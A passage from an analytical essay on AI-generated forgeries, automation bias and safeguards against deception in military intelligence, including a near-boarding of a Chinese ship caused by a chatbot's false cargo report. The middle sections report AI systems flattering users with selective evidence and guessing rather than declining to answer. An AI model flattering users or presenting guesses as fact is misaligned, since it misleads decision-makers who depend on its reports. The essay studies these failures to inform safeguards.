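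Ryan and Singer think claims of a "transparent" battlefield are exaggerated, since the Kursk attack would otherwise have been impossible. Their examples show that armies can still fool sensors by placing objects, troops and transmitters where the enemy will detect them. A forger with only a computer can't do that, and would have to break into the network that carries the sensors' data.

### The warning of August 2026

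Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, worries more about the combined effect of many forgeries on trust than about any single one. He told a conference in Honolulu in August 2026 that simple AI tools were undermining military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. If leaders cannot agree on what has happened, they will find it harder to act together to deter an attack. Bradley's own staff had played jokes with AI fakes that most outsiders would probably have believed.

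An American counter-intelligence official told Defense One that every source of information would become "increasingly suspect". Bradley said that the government was working to protect its data from attacks by AI agents, which he said were still to come. Neither gave an example of a forgery that had entered a trusted system. The Intercept (2025) reported that Bradley's command was seeking AI tools to influence audiences online, so its officers know what such tools can do, but may also have a reason to stress the threat.

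Some evidence suggests that the public has lost trust. A 2023 University College Cork study, cited by GovConWire, found people dismissing real footage of the war in Ukraine as fake. It is much harder to find out whether leaders have begun to dismiss genuine intelligence for the same reason.

### Do trusted sources hold, or do only failures become public?

| Forgery | Time before exposure | What exposed it |
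|---|---|---|
| Niger documents, 2001–2003 | About 17 months | Inspectors checked names and dates |
| Zelensky video, March 2022 | Less than a day | Zelensky replied |
| Call to Cardin, September 2024 | Probably minutes | The caller's questions |
| Rubio messages, June 2025 | Up to about two and a half weeks | Not public |
| Telegraph front page, May 2025 | About a week | Journalists looked for the original |
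| French coup video, December 2025 | Five days, for the president who believed it | He asked Macron |
| Lancaster bridge, December 2025 | About an hour and a half | An inspection |

The reassuring interpretation is that recent fakes failed quickly because their recipients could check them. Most exposures came from comparing the claim with something the forger did not control, such as the bridge or the real newspaper. This supports the control view and suggests that better-looking fakes would often fail too. The forgery that lasted longest was the one intelligence services passed on in summary.

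Alternatively, some forgeries may have worked but stayed secret, which would keep them out of the table. Victims have reasons to hide their mistakes, and forgers want to use the same method again. Suppose half of all failed attempts become public but only one success in twenty does. Ten public failures would then suggest about 20 failures in all. If there had also been 14 successes, there would still be a 49% chance that the public had heard of none of them. In that case, forgers would have succeeded in 14 of 34 attempts, or 41%, while the public record showed only failures.

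That argument is much stronger for small effects than for large ones. A forged document could distort a paragraph in a secret assessment without outsiders noticing. But if a forgery made a government mobilise, other governments, journalists and satellite companies would see the troops moving and ask why. Russia and Ukraine have each had strong reasons to try this on the other in nearly five years of war. The absence of any known case is fair evidence that forgeries have not caused large military movements, though it is poor evidence that intelligence files contain no forgeries.

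Exposing a forgery also protects only those who want the truth. In May 2017 hackers put false quotations from Qatar's ruler on the website of its state news agency. Qatar denied them within hours, but Saudi and Emirati media kept reporting them, and in June four Arab governments broke off relations with Qatar. American officials told the Washington Post that the United Arab Emirates had arranged the hack, which the Emirates denied. If the officials were right, at least one of the four governments knew the quotations were false and used them as an excuse.

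Better evidence could show which of the two readings is right. Inspectors with access to secret files could take a random sample of old assessments and trace each claim to its original source. If trusted sources keep forgeries out, the inspectors should find few that analysts had missed. Governments could also place authorised fakes in exercises and record how far each one got, so that both successes and failures are counted. The forgers' own records would reveal more. British historians learned from German files how much the Germans had believed in 1944, and a defector or a captured archive could provide the same kind of evidence about the forgeries of the 2020s.

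## Do analysts and commanders check what a machine tells them?

In one public case, an AI error led a government to move its forces. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had written the report with the help of a chatbot. There is no public case of an AI-made forgery causing a government to move its forces.

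### The Chinese ship

CNN broke the story on 18 September 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) relied on four unnamed people who knew about the episode.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about some intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

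Commanders treated the report as accurate. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, learned that AI had helped produce it, and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage.

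An anonymous source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That is one person's judgement, and an earlier mistake of the same kind ended peacefully. In 1993 American intelligence analysts, working without AI, believed that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it, and after weeks of argument inspectors in a Saudi port found no such cargo. But the governments had time to agree on an inspection, whereas in 2026 armed Americans were about to board a ship in the middle of a regional war.

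### Which check was missing and which worked

Early in the warning chain, before the chatbot's answer became a report, somebody should have compared it with the intelligence it was based on. The analyst apparently did not, and CNN's sources mentioned no supervisor or editor who did.

After that, people were less likely to check the report because it looked like any other. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who worked on an Air Force Research Laboratory paper about language models, says that using them "washes away signals about who the author is". An officer who knows a colleague's writing may notice when that colleague is unsure, but would find this harder if AI had written the text.

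The same comparison did catch the error, but it was made very late. Nobody has explained publicly what prompted it. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with finding the error. But Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces passages of CNN's story in which the analyst wrote the report and other officials found the error. The difference matters because a check by the report's own author would come much earlier than one by officials with aircraft already in the air.

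CNN's sources did not describe anyone deceiving the analyst, so this was an honest error. It shows how far a false report can travel, but not that an enemy could plant one. A planted report might also have been harder to stop. Checking a report against its sources exposes a chatbot's mistake, but if somebody had forged the manifest, the report would have matched it.

CNN did not say what the ship was really carrying or where it was going, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, published in China's state-run Global Times, Feng (2026) adds that CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The public does not know who approved the operation, how long the report circulated, or how the analyst worded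 the question. The Pentagon gave CNN no comment.

According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces had no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when choosing targets. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing the American military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

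Three Democratic senators asked for independent investigations within days of the story, according to *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026). They also asked about a strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting system had reportedly relied on outdated map data. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports that attribute the deaths of about 120 children at a school there to old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes the system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so the strike is weaker evidence that AI output goes unchecked than the Chinese ship case.

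### Automation bias

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the error happened under direct human supervision. That would not surprise psychologists who study automation, who distinguish two mistakes people make when using a machine's help. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong recommendation. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. In a warning chain, an error of commission could turn a machine's mistake into a false alarm, and an error of omission could cause a missed warning.

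Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested whether people catch a computer's mistakes in a simple flight simulator. Students watched a set of accurate gauges, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, its users noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, its users followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

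During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the batteries worked largely automatically and that their operators had learned in training to trust the software.

Accepting a tool's output without checking it is often reasonable, which makes the habit hard to break. Suppose one in 200 of a tool's summaries is wrong and checking each one takes half an hour. A staff would then spend an average of 100 hours for each error it found. That much checking is well worth doing before boarding a Chinese ship, but not for a list of spare parts. The same people use the same tool for both, however, and they form their habits on the routine work. War adds pressure to go faster. A former senior military official told Defense One that after about two weeks of any conflict, the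 planned targets run out and commanders start demanding new ones.

Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect if each relies on the others to catch errors. Suppose three people read a report in turn, and each would catch half of all errors if nobody else were checking. If they all stayed that careful, only 12.5% of errors would get past all three. If each catches only 10% because two others are also reading the report, 73% get through.

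### Experiments with AI advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest experiment on AI advice in a military setting. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. People first answered alone. Some then saw a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers varied how competent they said the analyst or system was.

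People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to follow it too readily, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If this pattern still holds, the spread of AI since then may have moved many people from the wary group into the overconfident one. The Pentagon now wants to give three million military and civilian staff access to AI models, and most of them will not be experts. However, the study's participants were members of the public with no training in aircraft recognition, and no lives depended on their answers.

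*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, published in January 2026 by Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School, reports three experiments in which 1,372 people answered reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Some could ask a chatbot for help, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong, compared with people who had no chatbot. When people asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they followed it about four times in five. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

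Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of thinking for themselves. The study's design supports the explanation that people mostly didn't look for the AI's mistake, although Defense One reported that they relied on AI even when they knew it was wrong. In later experiments, neither time pressure nor payment with immediate feedback removed the effect.

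Accepting a chatbot's answers without checking them can be sensible in a quiz but dangerous for a warning staff. If people gain 25 points when the chatbot is right and lose 15 when it is wrong, they do better on average as long as it is right more than 37.5% of the time. But if each mistake does 50 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the chatbot has to be right more than about 98% of the time for the benefits to outweigh the harm.

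Public experiments with serving intelligence analysts are scarcer, but doctors are a useful comparison because they are also trained professionals who interpret ambiguous evidence and whose mistakes can kill. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan on six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. The study had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

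### Chatbots that agree with the user

In the experiments above, the machine gave a wrong answer. A chatbot can also mislead with true statements if it picks only those that fit what the user already thinks. In February 2026, Batista and Griffiths of Princeton University tested this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*.

They adapted a classic puzzle in which people try to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. In the original version, the experimenter says that 2, 4, 6 fits the rule. Many people guess that the numbers must go up by two, and then test sets such as 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24. These also fit, so people become more certain, though the real rule is only that the numbers must increase. They would discover their mistake by trying a set such as 1, 2, 10, which breaks their guessed rule but fits the real one.

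Batista and Griffiths had 557 people work on a puzzle of this kind using examples from AI. People given randomly chosen examples of the true rule discovered it about five times as often as people who used an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot did about as much damage as one the researchers had told to flatter users. In the paper's words, as quoted by Defense One, its effect was "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth".

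Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50% chance that an enemy is bluffing and asks an AI tool for evidence. The tool finds five reports, each twice as likely to exist if the enemy is bluffing as if it is not. If the reports are a fair sample, the chance of a bluff rises to 97%. But if the tool searched thousands of files for signs of a bluff, it might have found five such reports whether or not the enemy was bluffing, and the chance should stay close to 50%. Stalin's files in June 1941 would have contained many reports suggesting that Germany was bluffing.

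The number puzzle is very different from intelligence analysis, and its participants had no colleagues to argue with. But it shows that staff could check every fact in an AI summary, find them all correct, and still end up with a false belief. They would also have to ask what the tool left out. Nobody has reported whether flattery contributed to the error about the Chinese ship. It could have if the analyst asked whether the cargo was nuclear rather than what it was.

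### How often models guess

Some current models are much more likely than others to guess at a factual question instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The last column applies each rate to a hypothetical set of 100 questions, of which the model answers 70 correctly.

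| Model | Rate of guessing | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% | 15 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% | 1 |

At a rate of 59%, the model in this example would give 88 answers and get 18 of them wrong, which is about one in five rather than 59%. The real models also differ in how much they know, so the one that guesses least does not always make the fewest mistakes.

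The test is a weak guide to intelligence work. Its questions have known answers, whereas an analyst usually asks about something an enemy is hiding. The chatbot in the ship incident also had documents to work from. It may have misread them or joined two unrelated facts, and a test of what a model remembers doesn't measure either mistake. The armed forces may also use older models, or give them instructions that change how readily they guess. A model that never guesses would be a problem too, because a warning staff needs to hear about a possible attack before anyone can be sure of it. Still, the rates show that leading models differ widely in how readily they guess, so a government's choice of model could matter as much as its training of analysts.

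### Slovic and Lin: accurate information can mislead too

Slovic and Lin (2026), a psychologist and a security scholar, argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that better models and more careful checking would not solve the whole problem. They say present-day AI could help cause a nuclear war while people remain formally in charge, even if it never recommends a strike.

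Slovic and Lin start with what they call psychic numbing, which means that people's feelings about mass death do not grow in proportion to the number of victims. Leaders also give most attention to whatever is immediate and easy to picture, such as saving their own troops, and too little to famine or the collapse of hospitals later on. AI then adds warnings, images and interpretations faster than anyone can absorb them. In Slovic and Lin's hypothetical exercise, an AI system correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official takes the movement as possible preparation for an attack.

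The main evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. They read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and about a nuclear strike on a city that would end it sooner with no more American troop deaths. One version of the strike would kill 100,000 civilians and the other 2 million. Among people who saw only one version, 31.6% supported the smaller strike and 27.6% supported the larger.

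The participants later saw both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million fell to 5.1%, but support for using one of the two weapons rose to 40%, because the smaller strike now looked moderate. Slovic and Lin conclude that accurate information alone cannot ensure that a leader gives suffering its proper weight.

The experiment supports that conclusion, but it did not involve AI, so it cannot show that AI makes the problem worse. Its participants were ordinary citizens with no advisers and no responsibility for the result. Its most useful finding for this subject is that adding a terrible choice to the list of options made a slightly less terrible one more popular, though every figure was the same as before. An AI system that drafts options for a president could have this effect without stating anything false or having any aim of its own. A human staff could too, and the Pentagon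 has been preparing option lists for presidents since long before AI.

### Distrust, experience and AI that catches human errors

People do not always defer to machines. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes tended to choose a human forecaster instead, even when they had seen the human do worse. In a Taiwan crisis exercise that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, participants took longer to decide because they stopped to examine the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations. Stanislav Petrov also distrusted the Soviet satellite system in 1983.

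Distrusting a machine can also lead to deaths. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members who expected an attack misread the display and told the captain that it was descending towards them. Teaching officers to doubt all AI would prevent some errors like the one in 2026 but cause more like the one in 1988, so they need to know when a particular machine is likely to be wrong.

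Experience seems to help people check what a machine tells them, but only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions they believed came from AI. The researchers had made some of them wrong on purpose.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
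| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted bad AI advice more than twice as often as beginners, but the advice still misled many of them. These veterans had learned to read scans before they had AI. Analysts who use AI from their first week may never develop the same independent judgement, and Defense One found little sign that the Pentagon was monitoring this. Shorter training has had mixed results. Two minutes of it made NATO officials better at estimating probabilities, but 20 hours did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from bad advice.

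Officers caught the false missile alarms of 1979 and 1980 by comparing separate sets of data. The commanders who received the ship report apparently had only that report until someone went back to the intelligence behind it. But the students using the flight simulator also had accurate gauges, and many ignored them. A second source seems to help most when consulting it is part of the job, as it was for the missile-warning crews.

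AI can also be the second source. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists working with AI detected 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it, with no significant increase in false alarms. The AI marked suspicious areas that a tired person might miss, and people still made the final decision. A similar system used by a warning staff might have flagged the contradictory intercepts that American analysts left out after the Gulf of Tonkin incident.

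The comparison with hospitals is limited because a warning staff has far fewer chances to learn whether its trust in a machine is justified. Hospitals can learn within months or years which scans showed cancer, so they can measure how often the AI and the radiologists are wrong and adjust how much they rely on each. A warning staff may work for decades without seeing the attack it is looking for.

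## Which safeguards have worked against deception

A staff that rarely meets a real deception cannot easily measure how well its safeguards work. The evidence comes from a few exposed deceptions, some well-documented failures and a few experiments. Nearly every safeguard also makes a true warning slower or easier to miss.

### Heuer's paradox

The easiest safeguard is to tell analysts to watch for deception. Heuer thought this could make matters worse, because suspicious analysts rely on their preconceptions and discard reports that do not fit them. If the deceiver is reinforcing those preconceptions, the analysts discard the true reports.

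Warning an analyst that some reports are fake can make the analyst's judgment worse. Suppose six true reports point to an attack and four planted ones point to an exercise. An analyst who expects an exercise hears the warning and discards three of the true reports. The reports favored an attack by 6 to 4, but those that remain favor an exercise by 4 to 3.

Suspicion is also hard to disprove, because an analyst can make almost any evidence fit a theory of deception. James Angleton, who ran counter-intelligence at the CIA from 1954 to 1974, believed Soviet deception was everywhere. The agency locked up Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1964, for more than three years because it suspected he was a plant, and later accepted him as genuine. Bruce (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*, writes that this experience left the CIA's clandestine service hostile to the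 whole subject. As a result, the agency was not suspicious enough in the following decade.

Two weeks before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the commander of Israel's Unit 8200 circulated a letter warning that the error of 1973 could recur and asking the unit to redouble its vigilance (Bar 2024, *7 October*). Reminding people that they could be wrong is little help if they don't know which belief to doubt.

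### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer wanted analysts to compare explanations instead of defending one. In his method, analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst lists every plausible explanation, lists the evidence, and marks whether each item of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst then sets aside items that fit them all and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. Finally, the analyst checks which items the conclusion depends on and lists future signs that would change it.

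A simplified version for Israel in early October 1973 could look like this:

| Evidence | Fits an exercise? | Fits an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt masses troops along the canal | Yes | Yes |
| Egypt announces an exercise | Yes | Yes |
| Egypt lacks the air power to attack Israeli airfields | Yes | No |
| The deployments are larger than in earlier exercises | No | Yes |
| The Soviet Union flies its advisers' families out | No | Yes |
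| Items that do not fit | 2 | 1 |

The announcement of an exercise reassured the Israelis, but it should not have counted as evidence, because an attacker would have made the same announcement. In the table, one more item points towards an attack than against it. But anyone filling it in today knows what happened next, and an analyst at the time might have chosen different rows.

The method has exposed at least one real deception. In March 1990 Libya staged a fire at its chemical weapons plant at Rabta, and American intelligence at first reported the fire as real. An analyst who had just taken the CIA's course on deception re-examined the evidence using competing hypotheses. The plant was intact and still making weapons. According to Bruce, the Libyans had painted burn marks on the walls, burned tyres to make smoke and sent ambulances to suggest casualties.

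The best-known test of the method was less encouraging. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation to half a day's training in the method or no training. The analysts then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using twelve facts about him and each tribe's share of the population. Those who used the method chose the right tribe 36% of the time, compared with 33% for the others and the 25% expected from guessing.

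Only 12% of the trained analysts took the tribes' sizes into account, compared with 52% of the untrained, probably because the method has no step for it. The same omission could lead a warning staff to raise false alarms, since exercises are far more common than attacks. Only five of the 25 trained analysts judged the tribes by the contradicting evidence alone, as the method requires. However, 15 of the 25 checked how far their conclusion depended on their assumptions, compared with only one untrained analyst. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that the method did not make the same analysts' probability estimates more accurate either.

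The experiment had so few analysts that it could have missed a benefit of 20 percentage points. It also provides little evidence about detecting lies, because the captured man had taken a truth serum. Heuer thought that people often fail because they never list the right explanation, but the analysts were given all four possible answers, so the experiment did not test this. It is fair evidence that the method does not improve how analysts weigh evidence, but weak evidence about whether it helps them expose a deception.

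The method mainly guards against staffs misleading themselves. It takes hours, so it suits a slow crisis but is useless in a missile alert. A language model could draft the table in minutes and suggest explanations that the analyst had missed. But the method counts items of evidence, and AI makes those items easy to fabricate. In the 1973 table, one forged report that was inconsistent with an attack would be enough to produce a tie.

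### Devil's advocates

After 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against its own assessments, on the recommendation of the Agranat Commission. The unit's Aramaic name, Ipcha Mistabra, means roughly "the opposite is more likely."

In September 2023 the unit did what its founders intended. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that the unit's chief wrote to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. The chief repeated this at the intelligence branch's annual assessment on the 26th and to the head of military intelligence on the 27th, ten days before Hamas attacked.

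This account comes from a letter the officer wrote two months after the attack. The warnings apparently gave no date and did not describe an invasion, but they contradicted the belief that Hamas was deterred. The Cipher Brief says that senior officials ignored both papers and that the unit had shrunk to a handful of staff.

The unit's fate fits Betts's warning that people learn to ignore an official whose job is to dispute every consensus. Such an office will produce a paper predicting war whether or not war is coming, so a leader learns nothing from the paper's existence. A leader learns more when an analyst who shared the consensus rejects it without being assigned to, because that happens less often.

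After 1973, Israel also encouraged different agencies to research the same questions. Ynetnews' *Examining the failures of Israel's intelligence on October 7* describes this overlap and argues that assessments kept failing anyway. Several agencies can make the same mistake if they share the same theory.

AI could argue against any assessment at almost no cost and with no career at risk. That would remove the excuse that a devil's advocate unit is too small, but leaders could ignore a machine's objections even more easily than an officer's. Devil's advocates are a response to self-deception, and leaders who took every objection seriously would face more false alarms. One remedy is to require the staff to answer the strongest objection in writing before rejecting it. This takes perhaps an hour and records who dismissed which objection.

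### A separate counter-deception staff

Heuer also suggested a staff that specialises in deception. It would learn how particular enemies deceive and, without opposing every consensus, test for deception on questions too large for one analyst, such as whether the Soviet Union was hiding missiles.

The CIA has twice built a counter-deception capability and then let it decline. Bruce, who worked in both efforts, dates the first to 1982, when the agency created a group of fewer than ten analysts under its director William Casey, a veteran of wartime intelligence. It added a seven-day course in 1985. After Casey left in 1987, managers dispersed the group, and the agency later dropped the course. James Woolsey, director from 1993 to 1995, revived the work. A graduate programme trained more than 750 people from 2002 to 2015, but most other parts of the effort were fading after 2001.

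Detecting deception was no single department's job, and major deceptions were too rare for the work to compete with counterterrorism for funding. Managers also began saying that every analyst should be a deception analyst, which made specialists look unnecessary. A staff that exposes a deception also shows that colleagues were fooled by it, as happened with the fire at Rabta.

One success came in the early 1980s, when an Air Force group compared ten years of satellite images and found that two supposed research sites near Moscow were underground wartime command posts. But Bruce argues for rebuilding the discipline, and a list of successes does not show how many deceptions the staffs missed or imagined. The analyst who exposed the Rabta fire had taken the course, and exposed the fire after the CIA had begun to break up its first group. That suggests training can matter as much as a separate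 office.

The Cipher Brief favors training all analysts over relying on a few designated dissenters. Bruce replies that without specialists, an agency loses its detailed knowledge of how each enemy deceives. General training seems enough to make an analyst suspect a painted wall, but comparing ten years of images requires full-time specialists.

If deception usually works, a counter-deception staff is a natural response, and AI would make it easier to produce forgeries for the staff to practise on. The main danger is that specialists who look for deception every day may, like Angleton, see it where there is none, including in true warnings.

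### Two sensors that must agree

Under the American two-sensor rule, an enemy or a fault would have to affect satellites and radars in the same way to make a false attack look real. Suppose each sensor independently gives a false alarm one time in 100 and misses one attack in 100.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Use one sensor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Warn if either detects an attack | About 2 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
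| Warn only if both detect an attack | 1 in 10,000 | About 2 in 100 |

Requiring satellites and radars to agree makes false alarms a hundred times rarer but missed attacks twice as common. It also means waiting minutes for radars to confirm what the satellites detected.

Comparing separate sets of sensor data has the best record of any safeguard, since it helped officers reject the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 within minutes. It follows from the control view because it gives the target a channel that the deceiver does not control. The same alarms showed that it is weak where both sets of data pass through the same equipment. If a shared computer falsely reports an attack one time in 1,000, false alarms rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, and better sensors would not remove the added alarms.

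AI software that merges the feeds could become that shared computer. A staff can avoid this by letting AI compare the feeds while people keep a separate display of each. People then have more to look at and lose some of the time the software saved.

### Proving who sent a message

Authentication means proving who sent a message. An American president ordering a nuclear strike has to give a code that confirms their identity. Computers can use a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) describes a Geneva workshop whose participants wanted this kind of proof at every stage of a crisis message.

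*Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025) proposes that leaders also use biometrics to identify themselves. It rates iris scans as highly secure with a low risk of misuse. It gives voiceprints only a medium security rating and a high risk of misuse, which is unsurprising now that AI can clone a voice. A simpler check against a false caller is to hang up and call back on a number already on file. This takes a minute or two and works however good the imitation is.

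But a genuine sender can still send something false. *Hackers Send Fake Nuclear Threat Alerts to Ukrainian and Russian Citizens* (Paganini, 2026) describes reports that hackers had sent false nuclear and attack warnings through both countries' emergency alert apps. People who received one had good reason to trust the app. A signature would not have helped if the hackers controlled the system that signs the alerts.

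People also have to act when a check fails. Britain's wartime sabotage service kept parachuting agents into German hands because its staff explained away missing security checks in radio messages. A strict rule against trusting messages without the check would have saved most of those agents, though it might have cut off a free agent whose radio garbled the check. In a missile alert, the same rule could make staff reject a true report from an officer who had lost a code. Authentication is a good defence against low-effort impersonation, but it doesn't catch the mistakes of a sincere official.

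### Marks of origin on images

Some cameras now digitally sign each photograph as they take it, and editing software can add a signed record of every change. Some AI companies also put hidden marks in the pictures their models make. An analyst can then check where a signed or marked image came from without judging whether it looks real.

These marks can fail because many websites strip the record when someone uploads a picture, and because a forger can use a model that adds no mark. In 2025 Nikon withdrew its cameras' signing certificates after a photographer found a way to make a camera sign an image it had not taken. A signature also cannot show whether the scene was staged. A signed photograph of the smoke at the Rabta plant would have been authentic, even though the smoke came from burning tyres.

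Most genuine pictures carry no mark, so a missing mark is little evidence that a picture is fake. Analysts who ignored unmarked images would discard most pictures from refugees and soldiers, who may be the first to see an army move. Marks are more useful for images that a government buys or takes itself, because it can require a signature on every image and investigate any without one.

### Tracing reports to their first source

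Intelligence staff can also record where each claim began and count sources instead of reports. Nearly a hundred American reports on Iraq's mobile laboratories came from one man, so they would have counted as one source. An analyst who knows where a claim began also knows which document to ask for. The forged papers about uranium from Niger went unexposed for more than a year partly because analysts worked from summaries instead of the papers themselves.

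Officials in the Reagan administration noticed that themes from Soviet propaganda aimed at Western academics and journalists were also appearing in secret American intelligence reports. Bruce says this made them wonder whether the agencies were unknowingly lending authority to Soviet disinformation. This is another reason to trace claims to their source, since secret reports and newspapers that agree may both be repeating what the same government said.

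Tracing a conclusion back to its sources would correct a habit that Heuer describes. People tend to accept or reject a source completely, so they treat a report that is 80% reliable as certain. If a conclusion needs three independent reports of this kind to be true, it has only a 51% chance of being right. Tracing shows analysts how many uncertain reports the conclusion depends on.

Secrecy is the main obstacle to tracing reports back to their original source. Agencies hide their agents' identities even from one another, so two offices may not know they are quoting the same person. With a shared code number for each source, they could spot the overlap without learning a name, though a spy inside the system would have one more clue to the source's identity. Tracing also takes time, and in a fast-moving crisis staff might hold back a true warning while they looked for the original source.

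AI could do most of this tracing, since software can attach the source's number to every sentence it summarises. But it could also hide the sources by merging many reports into one paragraph. In 2026, officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship only after someone checked the sources behind such a text. Tracing is the safeguard that best addresses both self-deception and a dishonest AI adviser because it lets people compare a summary with the evidence, though it cannot expose a lie in the original source.

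### Hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up a direct line the following year. In *Lost Signals*, Murphy (2026) asks whether leaders can still trust the hotlines that grew out of that crisis, and recommends political and technical changes.

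The hotline proved useful in June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake. President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet officers might otherwise have taken the flights for an intervention in the war. The hotline carries text and has never carried voice, so a cloned voice would be no use on it.

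Other lines have failed because of the people at each end. According to Steins, Russia began to use a military line in Syria for vague threats, until neither side trusted what it heard. When Russia warned the Americans to leave a position, the Americans replied that they were staying. The Russians misread the reply and attacked, and dozens of them were killed or wounded. China did not respond to American calls after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023.

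In the Geneva workshop's exercise, players led four fictional nuclear states. As communications broke down, they could no longer tell deliberate deception from technical failure. Messages through intermediaries helped confirm who was speaking but took time the players did not have. The Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the exercise, is designing its own hotline system, so it has a stake in the result. The problem is still plausible, because a silent line may mean a cut cable or a government that is about to attack.

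A hotline is most useful when both governments want to avoid war and a third party or a fault has misled one of them. It helps much less when one government is lying to the other, because the liar can use the line to reassure its victim or to stall. A leader who waits for the other side's answer before responding risks being deceived in this way.

### More time to decide

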